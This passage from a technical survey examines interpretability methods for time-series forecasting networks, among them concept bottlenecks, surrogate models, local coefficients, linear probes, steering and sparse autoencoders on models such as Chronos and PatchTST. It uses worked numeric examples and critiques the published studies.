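The task loss measures errors in the predicted failures. The concept loss compares the model's estimates of current overheating and stress with their labels, and the propagation loss compares its predictions of their next values with the labels for the next step. If true stress stays at 10 and the model estimates it correctly now but predicts 9.5 for the next step, the concept loss for stress is zero and the error appears only in the propagation loss. De Felice and colleagues propose this design but report no experiments with it.

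### Objections, and information that bypasses the concepts

De Felice and colleagues raise two objections to the view, held by many researchers, that it is enough to explain a model after training. They argue that such explanations leave users to translate inputs or hidden values into their own concepts, and can't guarantee that the model uses the patterns they describe. The first objection matters mainly when the inputs are not already the user's concepts. The second is too broad, because the theorem they cite for it, by Bilodeau and colleagues, covers only attributions that meet certain requirements. Changing an input and running the model again is also a way to explain a trained model, and it shows exactly how the forecast responds to that change.

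Another objection is that concept labels cost too much, particularly when the propagation loss requires them at many time steps. De Felice and colleagues answer that language models can suggest and label concepts, and that other methods can extract candidate concepts from trained networks. They add that labelling every few steps may be enough because concepts change gradually. They also cite Steerling-8B, a concept-based language model that reportedly matches models trained on 2 to 16 times as much data.

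Most of this evidence comes from text and images, where a language model can recognize many concepts directly. It is less clear how to label the wear inside a machine from temperature readings. The effort depends on the concept. A threshold labels overheating automatically, and a formula might label accumulated stress, but wear probably requires someone to inspect the machine. HNAM needed no extra labels because retailers already record promotions and holidays. Researchers are still working on concept bottlenecks for time series, for example in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026).

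De Felice and colleagues say that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is overstated. They point to concept models that matched opaque ones, and to extra pathways that can restore any accuracy lost by using concepts. The forecasting results partly support this view. Readable designs usually came within about 5% of comparable opaque networks, although the bottlenecks in Autoformer sometimes reduced accuracy by much more.

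The studies of N-BEATS, HNAM, PatchDecomp, IB-Forecast and the Autoformer bottlenecks did not compare those networks with pretrained models. Restricting N-BEATS to fixed curves changed its M4 error by about 0.1%, whereas Chronos-2, a pretrained model, had an error about 41% lower than that of N-BEATS on GIFT-Eval. A planner who chooses a readable network now loses accuracy mainly by giving up pretraining. It is unknown how much accuracy a readable network would lose if it were pretrained on the same scale.

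The extra pathways weaken the explanation. Suppose a demand model computes

forecast = 100 + 20 × promotion + r

where r comes from an unrestricted network that also receives the promotion flag. If r happens to be −20 whenever there is a promotion, the promotion has no effect on the forecast, although the readable part credits it with 20 units. A planner who sets the promotion concept to zero, while r still receives the original flag, would see the forecast drop from 100 to 80. The correction would make the forecast worse.

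Information can also leak through the concepts themselves. A model that reports overheating as a number between 0 and 1 might learn to output 0.8 for a hot machine under a light load and 0.9 for one under a heavy load. An engineer would read both as "probably overheating", but the next layer could use the difference to recover the load. Restricting the concept to exactly 0 or 1 prevents this but discards information that may improve the forecast.

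A free component like the one in van Sprang and colleagues' model is a compromise. It carries information that the named concepts leave out, which makes the network less likely to encode that information covertly in the concepts themselves. An analyst can switch the component off to measure how much the forecast depends on it. If the error rises sharply, the named concepts explain only a small part of the model's accuracy. De Felice and colleagues regard controlling such leaks over time as an open problem. In a model that carries its state forward, information that bypasses the concepts at one step can affect every later forecast.

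## Explaining a network through a simpler model

A planner who wants to keep an opaque forecaster can fit a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to its outputs. The surrogate learns to predict the forecasts, not demand itself. It might be a linear rule, a short list of if-then rules or a decision tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the usual aim as balancing the surrogate's disagreement with the original model against a penalty on the surrogate's complexity.

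### A line through four forecasts

Let a and b again be the deviations of yesterday's and last week's demand from 100. The least-squares line through the two-unit network's forecasts for the four example days is

forecast = 104.75 + 0.48a + 0.37b

| Yesterday | Same day last week | Network | Line | Network's weights on the two lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 96 | 106.4 | 108.0 | 0.8 and 0.4 |
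| 110 | 120 | 118.0 | 117.0 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| 90 | 104 | 100.0 | 101.5 | 0 and 0 |
| 96 | 90 | 101.2 | 99.1 | 0.2 and −0.2 |

The line reproduces 95% of the variation in the network's forecasts (R² = 0.95). But none of the network's four regions uses the line's weights, 0.48 and 0.37. The line also shows neither of the network's faults, because the line's weight on last week is always positive and the line can forecast less than 100. When both lags are exactly average, the network forecasts 100 and the line forecasts 104.75.

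The R² is inflated because a line with three adjustable numbers will almost always fit four points closely. The standard correction for the number of parameters lowers it to 0.85. If the planner instead used thousands of days on which the lags varied independently, each normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the weights would be 0.4 and 0.2 and the R² would be 0.73.

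A surrogate can have a high R² on plenty of data and still misrepresent the rule the network uses. Suppose the planner fits the line to a busy season in which both lags average 130, again with a standard deviation of 10. The line's weights are now 0.7 and 0.5, and its R² is 0.99. But the network uses weights of 0.8 and 0.4 on half of those days, and 0.6 and 0.6 on the other half. The same network also gets a different surrogate in each season.

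Language models show a similar gap. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven of them on yes-or-no reading questions. The median r² between two models was 0.72 for how strongly they favoured an answer, but only 0.45 for how much that changed when a sentence was deleted. Much of the agreement on answers arose because both models usually favoured the correct one. Forecasting models will probably agree on a series with a strong weekly cycle for the same reason. A useful check is to fit a second copy of the simple model to actual demand instead of the network's forecasts. If this copy matches the network's forecasts almost as closely as the surrogate does, we can learn little about the network in particular from the surrogate's score.

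### Learning from past forecasts

*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) uses backtesting to obtain training data for a surrogate model. It runs the forecaster at successive past dates, using the data available at each date, and records the forecasts. XGBoost, a large set of decision trees, then learns to predict those forecasts from features a planner would recognize, such as past sales, rolling averages, holidays and the day of the week. There are too many trees to read, but a fast algorithm computes their Shapley values. These values show how much each feature contributed to the surrogate's forecast, which is itself an approximation of the original model's forecast.

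Raykar and colleagues tested this method on five datasets. For a rule that repeats sales from 52 weeks earlier, the surrogate's most important feature was, correctly, sales 52 weeks earlier. On weekly sales of jeans, the surrogate's forecasts differed from that rule's by 3% on average. For another very simple rule, the average of the last six values, the difference was 10%. In general, the surrogate matched complex forecasters less closely. None of the six forecasters was a neural network, although the researchers suggest that the method would work for one.

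Their faithfulness test altered the series and checked whether the sum of the Shapley values changed with the original model's forecast. That sum is the surrogate's forecast minus its average, so the test compares the two models' outputs again and would not detect an explanation that credits the wrong feature. Even so, the highest average correlation for explanations of single forecasts was 0.65, for the six-value average.

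### A surrogate for an ensemble

The AutoGluon-TS software combines several forecasters, which can include ARIMA, recurrent networks and the pretrained model Chronos. No single attribution method suits all of these. In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma of AWS Supply Chain first shuffled the ensemble's inputs to see which mattered, but the results were unstable. They then fitted LightGBM, a decision-tree model, to the ensemble's point forecasts and computed Shapley values for it. They gave this simpler model few lags so that the credit would not spread over too many inputs.

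The data were 70 daily sales series from the M5 competition, one for each combination of store and department. The ensemble trained on 1,913 days and forecast the next 28. Before fitting the surrogate, Zhao and Ma rescaled each series by its own mean and standard deviation. They illustrate the reason with three products that sell about 1,180, 117 and 12 units a week, an average of 436. Without rescaling, the smallest product's Shapley values for an ordinary week would have to add up to about −424, the difference between its usual sales and that average.

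Zhao and Ma show in plots that most of the surrogate's forecasts lie close to the ensemble's, but they give no overall score for the agreement. Their main numerical result, a correlation of 0.961, comes from a different test. They added an artificial price effect to the demand data, retrained the surrogate, and compared its Shapley values for price with the effect they had added. The result shows that trees and Shapley values can recover an effect from data that contain it, but not that the ensemble uses price in the same way, because they didn't test the ensemble's response to price. The correlation would also be just as high if every Shapley value were half the correct size, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

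The more useful part of the study may be its forecastability check, which measures how strongly regular cycles dominate a series compared with noise. For series closer to noise, forecasts were less accurate and the surrogate matched the ensemble less closely. The two models' forecasts were almost identical for household goods at a Californian store but visibly different for hobby goods at a Texan store. An analyst could use the check to flag or withhold explanations for series that score no better than noise.

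This filter would remove most explanations for individual products, the level at which a warehouse places orders. Of the 70 store-and-department series, 94.3% passed, but only 16.3% of the 3,049 individual products did. The planner can also check whether the surrogate and the ensemble agree before demand is known, by comparing their forecasts for the day in question.

When the surrogate's forecast differs from the ensemble's, Zhao and Ma offer an optional correction that multiplies every Shapley value by the same factor, so that their sum plus the average forecast equals the ensemble's forecast. Suppose the average forecast is 100 and the surrogate forecasts 106, with Shapley values of 5 for yesterday's demand and 1 for a promotion. If the ensemble forecasts 112, the values become 10 and 2, although the extra 6 units could have come from anything. If the ensemble forecasts 97, they become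 −2.5 and −0.5. Zhao and Ma acknowledge that the correction has no theoretical support, and it also hides the gap between the two forecasts, which is the only visible sign that the surrogate has failed.

### Surrogates for a single forecast

A local surrogate only has to imitate the model near one input. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. According to *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), LIME creates altered copies of the input, runs the original model on them, fits a simple model that gives more weight to the closest copies, and reads off the simple model's coefficients.

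For the day with 110 and 96 units, if no copy changes either lag by more than 3 units, all the copies fall in the same linear region and a linear surrogate recovers the network's weights of 0.8 and 0.4 exactly. If the weighted copies are instead spread normally around that day with a standard deviation of 10, the surrogate's coefficients become 0.57 and 0.23. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures local agreement as the root mean squared difference between surrogate and model over 50,000 artificial inputs within a chosen radius. This score can reveal a poor fit, but the analyst still has to choose the radius.

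Choosing what counts as "local" is harder for time series. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) asks whether it should mean neighbouring dates or dates with similar histories. It also warns that the altered copies can be unrealistic series, and that explanations can change drastically from one day to the next even if the model is stable. Some of these changes may be real, though, because the network's weights do jump when the warehouse's inputs cross from one region to another.

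*TS-MULE* (2021) adapts LIME to forecasting by treating each segment of the series as a single feature. It compares five new ways of choosing the segments with a plain division into equal lengths. Each coefficient then describes the effect of altering a segment, such as last week, rather than the effect of a one-unit increase on a particular day.

### Exact coefficients through time

With access to the network, an analyst can calculate the local weights instead of fitting them. For each day, Wildi and Hadji Misheva take the gradient and add an intercept:

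intercept = forecast − Σ (weight × input)

The result is a linear equation that reproduces that day's forecast exactly. For the four example days, the warehouse network gives

- 110 and 96: −20 + 0.8 × yesterday + 0.4 × last week
- 110 and 120: −20 + 0.6 × yesterday + 0.6 × last week
- 90 and 104: 100
- 96 and 90: 100 + 0.2 × yesterday − 0.2 × last week

The last two equations show faults that the least-squares line does not. Each equation holds throughout its region, but Wildi and Hadji Misheva used smooth sigmoid networks, for which an equation is exact only at the day's inputs. They therefore also derived a formula for how quickly the equation's weights change around that point.

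Plotting the coefficients over time shows when a network's rule changes. For the Bitcoin networks described earlier, the average weights hardly moved, which is why a two-number formula could summarize them. Wildi and Hadji Misheva then used the small remaining movements as a risk signal. They sold whenever the weight on the oldest of the six returns fell into the lowest seventh of its values over the past 100 days. The table shows what happened on the following day, in data that the networks had not trained on:

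| Weight on the oldest return | Days with a rise (%) | Average return (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually low | 51.1 | −0.509 |
| Normal | 53.8 | 0.244 |
| Unusually high | 45.9 | 0.305 |
| All days | 52.2 | 0.142 |

After a low weight, prices rose about as often as usual, but the average return was negative, so the losses must have been larger than the gains. Wildi and Hadji Misheva suggest that panic selling weakens the dependence between past and future returns. The evidence is thin because they give no standard errors, and Bitcoin often moves by several per cent a day, so an average over the roughly 180 low-weight days could easily be off by 0.3 points. The networks' parameters were fixed during the test, so the weights on any day depended only on the last six returns. A simple measure of recent volatility might have given a similar signal.

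The study also proposed extreme weights as a sign of fraud or other unusual activity. Two of the alarms coincided with well-known Twitter messages about Bitcoin in May and June 2021, but the study had no confirmed fraud cases to test against.

The coefficients were more convincing as a check on the model. They were nearly constant for networks trained on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, but for networks trained on the index's price level, they drifted over time in a way that was hard to reconcile with how share prices behave. Wildi and Hadji Misheva took this drift as a reason to distrust the price-level networks' forecasts.

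Exact coefficients always give a network's true response to a small change, but they produce a separate equation for each day or region, while a global surrogate produces a single equation. Exact coefficients also require a model with a useful gradient. A forecast from decision trees changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a fitted line that averages over the steps is more informative.

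### Linear Lens

Despite its name, the Linear Lens method of Danish and colleagues calculates a share for each input rather than these coefficients. For each neuron, it multiplies every input by its weight, takes the absolute value, averages over the data and converts the results to shares. It therefore ignores signs, as Garson's formula does. In the warehouse network, with inputs measured from the mean and lags that vary by similar amounts, each lag would get a share of about 50% in both the sum unit and the difference unit.

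The method then computes the entropy of each neuron's shares, which is low when one input dominates and high when the shares are even. It classifies a neuron as responding to a single input if its entropy is more than 1.645 standard deviations below the layer's average, as "dead" if it is more than that far above, and as mixed otherwise. If the entropies were normally distributed, these cut-offs would class 90% of neurons as mixed whatever the network had learned, so the finding that about nine in ten neurons are mixed is weak evidence of mixing. In a model of an office building, the method classified one neuron as responding to a single input even though its largest share was only 35%.

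Danish and colleagues also built four artificial neurons with known roles and report that the method identified all of them. Under the published cut-offs, however, all four would count as mixed. One neuron got 95% of its influence from a single input, but its entropy was only 0.88 standard deviations below average.

### Extracting rules

The four equations for the warehouse network become a complete set of rules once the analyst adds the conditions for using each one. The choice of equation depends only on whether the two lags add up to more than 200 and whether yesterday was busier than the same day last week. If both are true, for example, the forecast is −20 + 0.8 × yesterday + 0.4 × last week. These rules match the network for every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes this from agreement on a finite set of points.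 A list of rules short enough to read can only approximate a network with thousands of regions.

*L2GTX* (2026) mentions a few methods that use events such as rising trends and local peaks to extract rules from time series classifiers. Researchers were already extracting rules from recurrent networks in the 1990s. They grouped similar hidden states and recorded which group followed which after each input. This produced a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that a person can follow. In 2001 Giles, Lawrence and Tsoi applied this method to networks that predicted whether exchange rates would rise or fall the next day. Some of the extracted rules resembled familiar trading ideas, such as following a trend or expecting a reversal. However, the rules described networks that were only slightly better than chance, getting the direction wrong about 47% of the time.

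## Reading the hidden states of forecasting models

To extract rules from recurrent networks, analysts grouped similar hidden states and then had to work out what each group meant. In most recent work, researchers either choose a property that an expert would recognize, such as a trend, and look for it in the hidden state, or split the hidden state into many parts and try to label each one. Both approaches need access to the model's internal numbers, so they work for open models such as Chronos-2 but not for TimeGPT.

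### Linear probes

A probe is a simple model that learns to recover a known property from a network's hidden states. The analyst runs the network on many series, records the hidden state each time, and fits

estimate = weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state + constant

The network doesn't change. If the estimates are accurate for new series, the hidden state contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

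When demand was 110 yesterday and 96 last week, the hidden state of the two-unit warehouse network is (6, 14). A probe could recover both lags from these values, since half of 6 + 14 is 10, yesterday's deviation from the mean of 100, and half of 6 − 14 is −4, last week's deviation. When demand was 90 yesterday and 104 last week, the hidden state is (0, 0), and no probe could recover either lag.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the forecast depends on the property it measures. If someone changes the hidden state from (6, 14) to (7, 11), the two probes' outputs change from 10 and −4 to 9 and −2, but the forecast is still 100 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.2 × 11 = 106.4.

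### Seven properties in two foundation models

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, probed every layer of Chronos and MOMENT. They generated artificial series of seven kinds, so they knew the correct value of each parameter:

| Kind of series | How they generated it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | φ × previous value + noise | φ |
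| Level shift | noise, plus Δ from time τ onwards | Δ, τ |
| Random walk | previous value + μ + noise | μ |
| Sum of sine waves | several waves + noise | frequencies |
| Time-warped sine wave | one wave, unevenly stretched in time, + noise | frequency |
| Trend | β × time + noise | β |
| Variance shift | noise whose spread changes at time τ | τ, both spreads |

The probes could recover most properties by about the second layer, and deeper layers added little. The exceptions were changes in variance and the timing of changes, which the probes kept recovering better with depth. Probes did better on Chronos than on MOMENT for all seven kinds. Frequency and time-warping were the hardest to recover in both models.

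Pandey and colleagues attribute the trouble with frequency to nonlinear entanglement in the hidden states, but some of it probably starts with the input. The slope of a series is a weighted sum of its values, so a linear probe could recover it from the raw values. The same kind of probe can't tell frequencies apart. A sine wave and its upside-down copy have the same frequency but average to zero at every point, so the probe's outputs for the two always average to its constant term, whatever the frequency. The network therefore has to apply some nonlinear step before a linear probe can read frequency.

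A linear function can't measure volatility. The sequences 90, 100, 110 and 110, 100, 90 are equally volatile, so a linear function that gave them the same score would also give that score to their average, 100, 100, 100, which isn't volatile. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, measured the effect in PatchTST, which uses a linear step to turn each patch of 16 values into a list of numbers. Probes on that list identified whether the patch rose or fell with 95% to 99.9% accuracy. For volatility and two similar properties, accuracy was only 28% to 55%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on these three properties rose mainly after the feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that passes each patch separately through a set of hidden neurons. On average over eight datasets, this layer improved the probes 3.2 times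 as much as attention did.

Frequency is sometimes easy to read from hidden states. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, found that the decoder layers of a very small Chronos model preserve it, though their probes only had to place clean sine waves in a higher or lower frequency band. They link some of the weaker results to the patches, since a wave that completes a whole number of cycles per patch makes every patch look the same. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovered the frequency of new sine waves with an R² of 0.951 in prior-data fitted networks, the type of model behind TabPFN-TS. With random weights the R² was 0.089, so training had created the readable form.

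Real series combine several properties, and Pandey and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of series did worse on mixtures of two. Yet the hidden state for a mixture pointed in nearly the same direction as the sum of the hidden states for its two parts, except when the mixture combined sine waves with a level shift. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all of a model's hidden states point in roughly the same direction, as is common in transformers, almost any sum would pass this test.

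### Comparing a probe with the input

A probe's score means little without a baseline, because the property may be just as easy to read from the series itself. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) probed Toto, Datadog's model for server metrics, for four labels on real monitoring data: how often the system records a value, the type of metric, the part of the system it comes from, and the number of variables. As baselines, they ran the same probes on a copy of Toto with random weights and trained four models directly on the raw series. The table gives macro-F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

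| Label | Toto | Toto with random weights | Best model on the raw series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording interval | 0.766 | 0.547 | 0.633 |
| Type of metric | 0.545 | 0.398 | 0.498 |
| Part of the system | 0.484 | 0.362 | 0.482 |
| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.250 | 0.961 |

A probe on Toto's hidden states predicted the recording interval clearly better than models trained on the raw series, and the type of metric slightly better. It was no better at predicting the part of the system and much worse at predicting the number of variables, possibly because it used an average over all the variables, which hides how many there are. The first two results don't mean that the raw series lack the information, since the models trained on them had only 500 series to learn from, while Toto had a large pretraining set.

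Mavani and colleagues also tested whether changing what a probe reads changes the forecast. They took quiet series and blended in hidden states from series that were about to have large spikes. The probe's estimate of future spikes rose more than it did with randomly chosen donors, but on average the forecasts were spikier than with random donors less than half the time. This resembles the move from (6, 14) to (7, 11). However, the spike probe was poor to begin with, with an R² of 0.11, about the same as a probe on six simple statistics of the input. It may have missed whatever Toto does use. (The next section returns to this gap between stored information and forecasts, which *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) also examines.)

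### Redundant layers and steering

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, compared hidden states across the layers of MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai, another pretrained model. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which was also used in the Autoformer bottlenecks. In the large versions, blocks of neighbouring layers had very similar hidden states, so they tried keeping only the first and last layer of each block, which removes the middle three layers from a block of five.

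After fine-tuning, a version of MOMENT-Large with all its blocks cut down used less than half the memory of the full model. Its MSE was 0.388 on ETTh1, against 0.385 for the full model, and 2.981 on influenza data, against 3.260. Without fine-tuning, the results varied, and some versions became much worse. Similar hidden states therefore don't prove that the layers between them do nothing, since fine-tuning may have trained the remaining layers to compute what the removed ones did. The shorter model still has fewer layers to inspect.

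Wiliński and colleagues then used hidden states to change forecasts, which researchers call steering. They ran the model on many constant series and many sine waves, took the median hidden state for each group at every layer, and computed

steering vector = median for sine waves − median for constant series

new hidden state = hidden state + λ × steering vector

When they gave the model a constant series and made this change at all layers and positions, the forecast began to oscillate. A vector for trends made it slope upwards, and a mixture of the two vectors produced both effects. Changing a single position wasn't enough. The strength λ also needed tuning, to about 0.1 for Chronos and 1 for MOMENT. *EIDOS* (2026), which introduces another pretrained model, applies a similar method to real weather and solar data.

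Steering is better evidence than a probe because it shows that the later layers turn a particular change in the hidden state into a pattern in the forecast. It doesn't show that the model normally produces trends this way, since the added vector may create hidden states that no real series would. Wiliński and colleagues also suggest using steering to adjust financial forecasts after unexpected news, but it is awkward for planning because λ isn't in units of demand or money. A warehouse planner who expects ten extra units a day can just add ten to each day's forecast.

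### More features than neurons

Probes find only the properties that someone thought to look for. Other properties are hard to identify by inspecting individual neurons, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a hidden state of two numbers has to record three events:

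- promotion: (1, 0)
- holiday: (−0.5, 0.87)
- payday: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer detects an event by multiplying the hidden state by that event's pair, number by number, and adding the products. On a promotion day the results are 1 for promotion and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negative values with zero leaves only the promotion. If a promotion falls on a holiday, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the promotion and the holiday are both detected, but at half strength. If all three events coincide, the hidden state is (0, 0) and none is detected. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. It also makes single neurons hard to label, since the first neuron here responds to all three events.

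A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such features. It is a second network that rewrites a hidden state x as a longer list z, most of which is zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

z = TopK(E(x − c) + d)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights, and c and d are lists of constants. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, and each column of D is the direction that its corresponding feature adds to the hidden state. Together, these directions are called the dictionary. In the example, a dictionary of three features could turn (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), which means "promotion only".

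Training does not label the features, so the analyst has to interpret each one by looking at the series that activate it or checking which known properties it correlates with.

### Removing features from Chronos

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter model with 24 encoder blocks that process the history and 24 decoder blocks that produce the forecast. The autoencoders converted the 1,024 numbers at each of six points in the model into 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. Mishra labeled a feature if its activity on artificial series correlated strongly enough with a known property of the series.

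| Point in the model | Features with a label (%) | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder block 5 | 4.9 | high frequency (97 features) |
| Encoder block 11 | 25.8 | upward level shift (1,024) |
| Encoder block 23 (the last) | 59.8 | seasonality (1,439) |
| Decoder block 11 | 3.1 | low frequency (83) |
| Decoder block 11, attention to the encoder | 4.2 | seasonality (91) |
| Decoder block 23 (the last) | 5.5 | low volatility (94) |

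Overall, 82.8% of the features got no label, and the labels that were assigned are rough. In encoder block 11, 1,024 features responded to upward level shifts and fewer than ten to downward ones, although a forecaster presumably needs to detect both. The labelling method may have caused some of that imbalance.

To find out which features matter, Mishra set one feature at a time to zero, rebuilt the hidden state, put it back into the model and measured the rise in CRPS on electricity-transformer data. The tests covered three encoder blocks, with a second, larger run on the last one:

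| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

All 392 feature removals made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that every tested feature holds information the model uses, and that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns.

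But each test both removed a feature and replaced the real hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Suppose the CRPS is 1.2 with the real hidden state, 3.5 with the full reconstruction and 3.6 with the reconstruction minus one feature. Compared with the original model, removing the feature seems to raise the CRPS by 2.4, but removing it from the reconstruction adds only 0.1. Mishra measured every rise in CRPS from the original model's score and doesn't report a score for the full reconstruction.

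The reconstruction seems to have caused much of the damage. In the larger run, removing any of 200 features raised the CRPS by almost the same amount, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The 200 features are unlikely to matter equally, but a shared reconstruction error of about 2.4 would explain the pattern. If so, the fact that all 392 removals made the forecasts worse is not evidence about the features.

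But reconstruction error can't explain differences between features in the same block. In block 11, the most damaging removal raised the CRPS 30 times as much as the median removal, so a few features there probably matter a lot. The exact sizes of the effects are less reliable. Removing one feature in that block raised the CRPS by 38.61, yet removing 64 together left the total CRPS at only 25.32. Each score in the smaller runs also uses only four sampled forecasts per series. Mishra doesn't report a label for the feature with the largest effect, so its importance doesn't show that the model depends on detecting level shifts.

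The same issue affects the study's most surprising result. When Mishra removed features together in the last encoder block, the CRPS fell from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that these features help with other kinds of data but worsen forecasts on this dataset. In the larger run, however, the CRPS barely changed, from 3.59 to 3.58. Subtracting the typical rise of 2.37 from 3.59 puts the original model's CRPS at about 1.2. Forecasts without the 200 features were therefore still far worse than the untouched model's, and the fall in the smaller run may only have reversed some of the error added by the reconstruction.

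### A small transformer without superposition

*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) measured the effect of the autoencoders' reconstruction alone. The study used a single-layer version of PatchTST, trained separately on each of eight benchmark datasets for four horizons. The autoencoders took as input the activations of the feed-forward layer's 32 to 256 hidden neurons.

If these neurons held many features in superposition, a larger dictionary should separate more of them, and forecasts from the reconstruction should improve. Yıldırım increased the dictionary from half as many features as neurons to four times as many, but this changed the forecast error by only 0.214% on average. For electricity use 96 steps ahead, the reconstruction raised the error by 3.28% with the small dictionary and by 2.89% with the large one. Yıldırım also made the ten most active features five times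 as strong, which moved the forecasts by an average of 0.031, or about 3% of a series' standard deviation.

These results are informative only if the layer affects the forecasts, so Yıldırım tested this by setting all its neurons to zero. The error rose in 28 of the 32 cases, by 131% for electricity at the shortest horizon but usually by less than 9% on the transformer-temperature datasets. The temperature results are therefore weak evidence, since any feature in the layer could have only a small effect on those forecasts. Electricity is the better test, and the large dictionary added little there too.

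Yıldırım concludes that good forecasts on these benchmarks don't require superposition, and that this helps explain why linear models such as DLinear compete so well. The first conclusion has good support, but the second goes further than the evidence, because a network can have few features and still compute them nonlinearly, as PatchTST does with volatility. Kim and Kim make this objection.

### Why both results can hold

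Mishra found features with large effects and Yıldırım found almost none, but the two studies differ in nearly every respect:

| | Mishra | Yıldırım |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 48 blocks, 710 million parameters | one layer, at most 256 hidden neurons |
| Training data | many series from many fields | one dataset per model |
| Where the autoencoder reads | the main stream between blocks | inside one feed-forward layer |
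| Change to a feature | set to zero | multiplied by five |
| Reconstruction measured alone | not reported | yes |

The training data may matter most in determining whether a forecasting model uses superposition. A network needs superposition only if it has more useful features than neurons. A model that forecasts only the temperatures of electrical transformers may need features for the level, the daily cycle and little else. A pretrained model has to handle retail sales, traffic and weather with the same weights. Most features that help with one of these are inactive for the others, and this sparsity allows superposition to work.

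The effect of a change on the forecast also depends on where the autoencoder is placed. In Chronos, Mishra altered the stream that carries everything later blocks receive from the encoder. In the small PatchTST, a shortcut carries information around the feed-forward layer, so a disturbance inside that layer may not ruin the forecast.

Mishra and Yıldırım also asked different questions. Mishra never varied the size of the dictionary, so the large effects in block 11 don't establish that Chronos uses superposition. A network with one feature per neuron could also have a few crucial features. Yıldırım doesn't claim that larger forecasting models lack superposition. Repeating his tests on a pretrained model would settle more than either study does alone.

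### Autoencoders designed for time series

An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats every hidden state separately, although neighbouring patches of a series are often nearly identical. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, build the structure of the data into the autoencoder. Some features are shared by all variables, while others belong to one variable, such as a particular temperature sensor:

reconstruction = shared features + features of this variable + constant

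Each feature has a gate, which determines whether it is active, and a separate estimate of its strength. Training penalizes features for switching on or off between neighbouring patches that look alike. After the main training, a short second stage trains the autoencoder to preserve the model's forecasts as well as its hidden states.

On three datasets of electrical transformer temperatures, the gap between PatchTST's own forecasts and those made from TSAE's reconstruction of its hidden states was 4% to 26% smaller than with the best of four other autoencoders. TSAE had an advantage in this comparison because only it received a second stage of training that directly reduces this gap. Its better reconstruction also didn't make its features more meaningful. On one dataset, another autoencoder's features had an average correlation of 0.75 with simple properties such as slope and volatility,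 compared with 0.57 for TSAE's.

Liu and Xie measure the effect of removing a feature from the full reconstruction, a control that Mishra's study lacks. They also compare each feature with another that is active about as often but tracks the simple properties less closely. Removing shared features that track such a property moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing the comparison features. For features of a single variable, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 3.0. They tested a handful of features chosen for their high correlations, so the results don't describe a typical feature. A typical patch activates more than 200 features, far too many for an analyst to read one by one.

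Customers of a closed model such as TimeGPT can't train an autoencoder on its hidden states. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, train one on the input series instead. It rewrites the series as a few active concepts and rebuilds it, and a term in the training loss keeps the model's forecast for the rebuilt series close to its forecast for the real one:

(forecast for the series − forecast for the rebuilt series)²

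The analyst can then remove a concept, rebuild the series without it and run the model on the result. This requires only ordinary queries to the model, and the altered series should look more realistic than one whose removed values are replaced with the mean. But the concepts describe the series, and the model may not compute anything like them.

The researchers score an explanation's faithfulness by how much the output changes when they remove the concepts it marks as relevant. For PatchTST on ETTh1, TimeSAE scored 2.12, against 1.90 for the next-best method and 1.00 for integrated gradients. The score compares the forecast for the original series with the forecast for the rebuilt series minus those concepts, so it counts reconstruction error as faithfulness, much as Mishra's comparison counts it as the effect of a feature. The term that keeps the two forecasts close should limit this error,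 but the score doesn't separate it out.

### What an analyst can do with features today

The most practical use is probably sorting past errors. An analyst with an open model could run it on successive past dates, record which features were active each time, and look for features that are much more common among the worst forecasts. Reading the histories that activate such a feature might reveal a type of series the model handles badly, such as demand just after a stock shortage. The feature can be useful for this even if it doesn't cause the errors.

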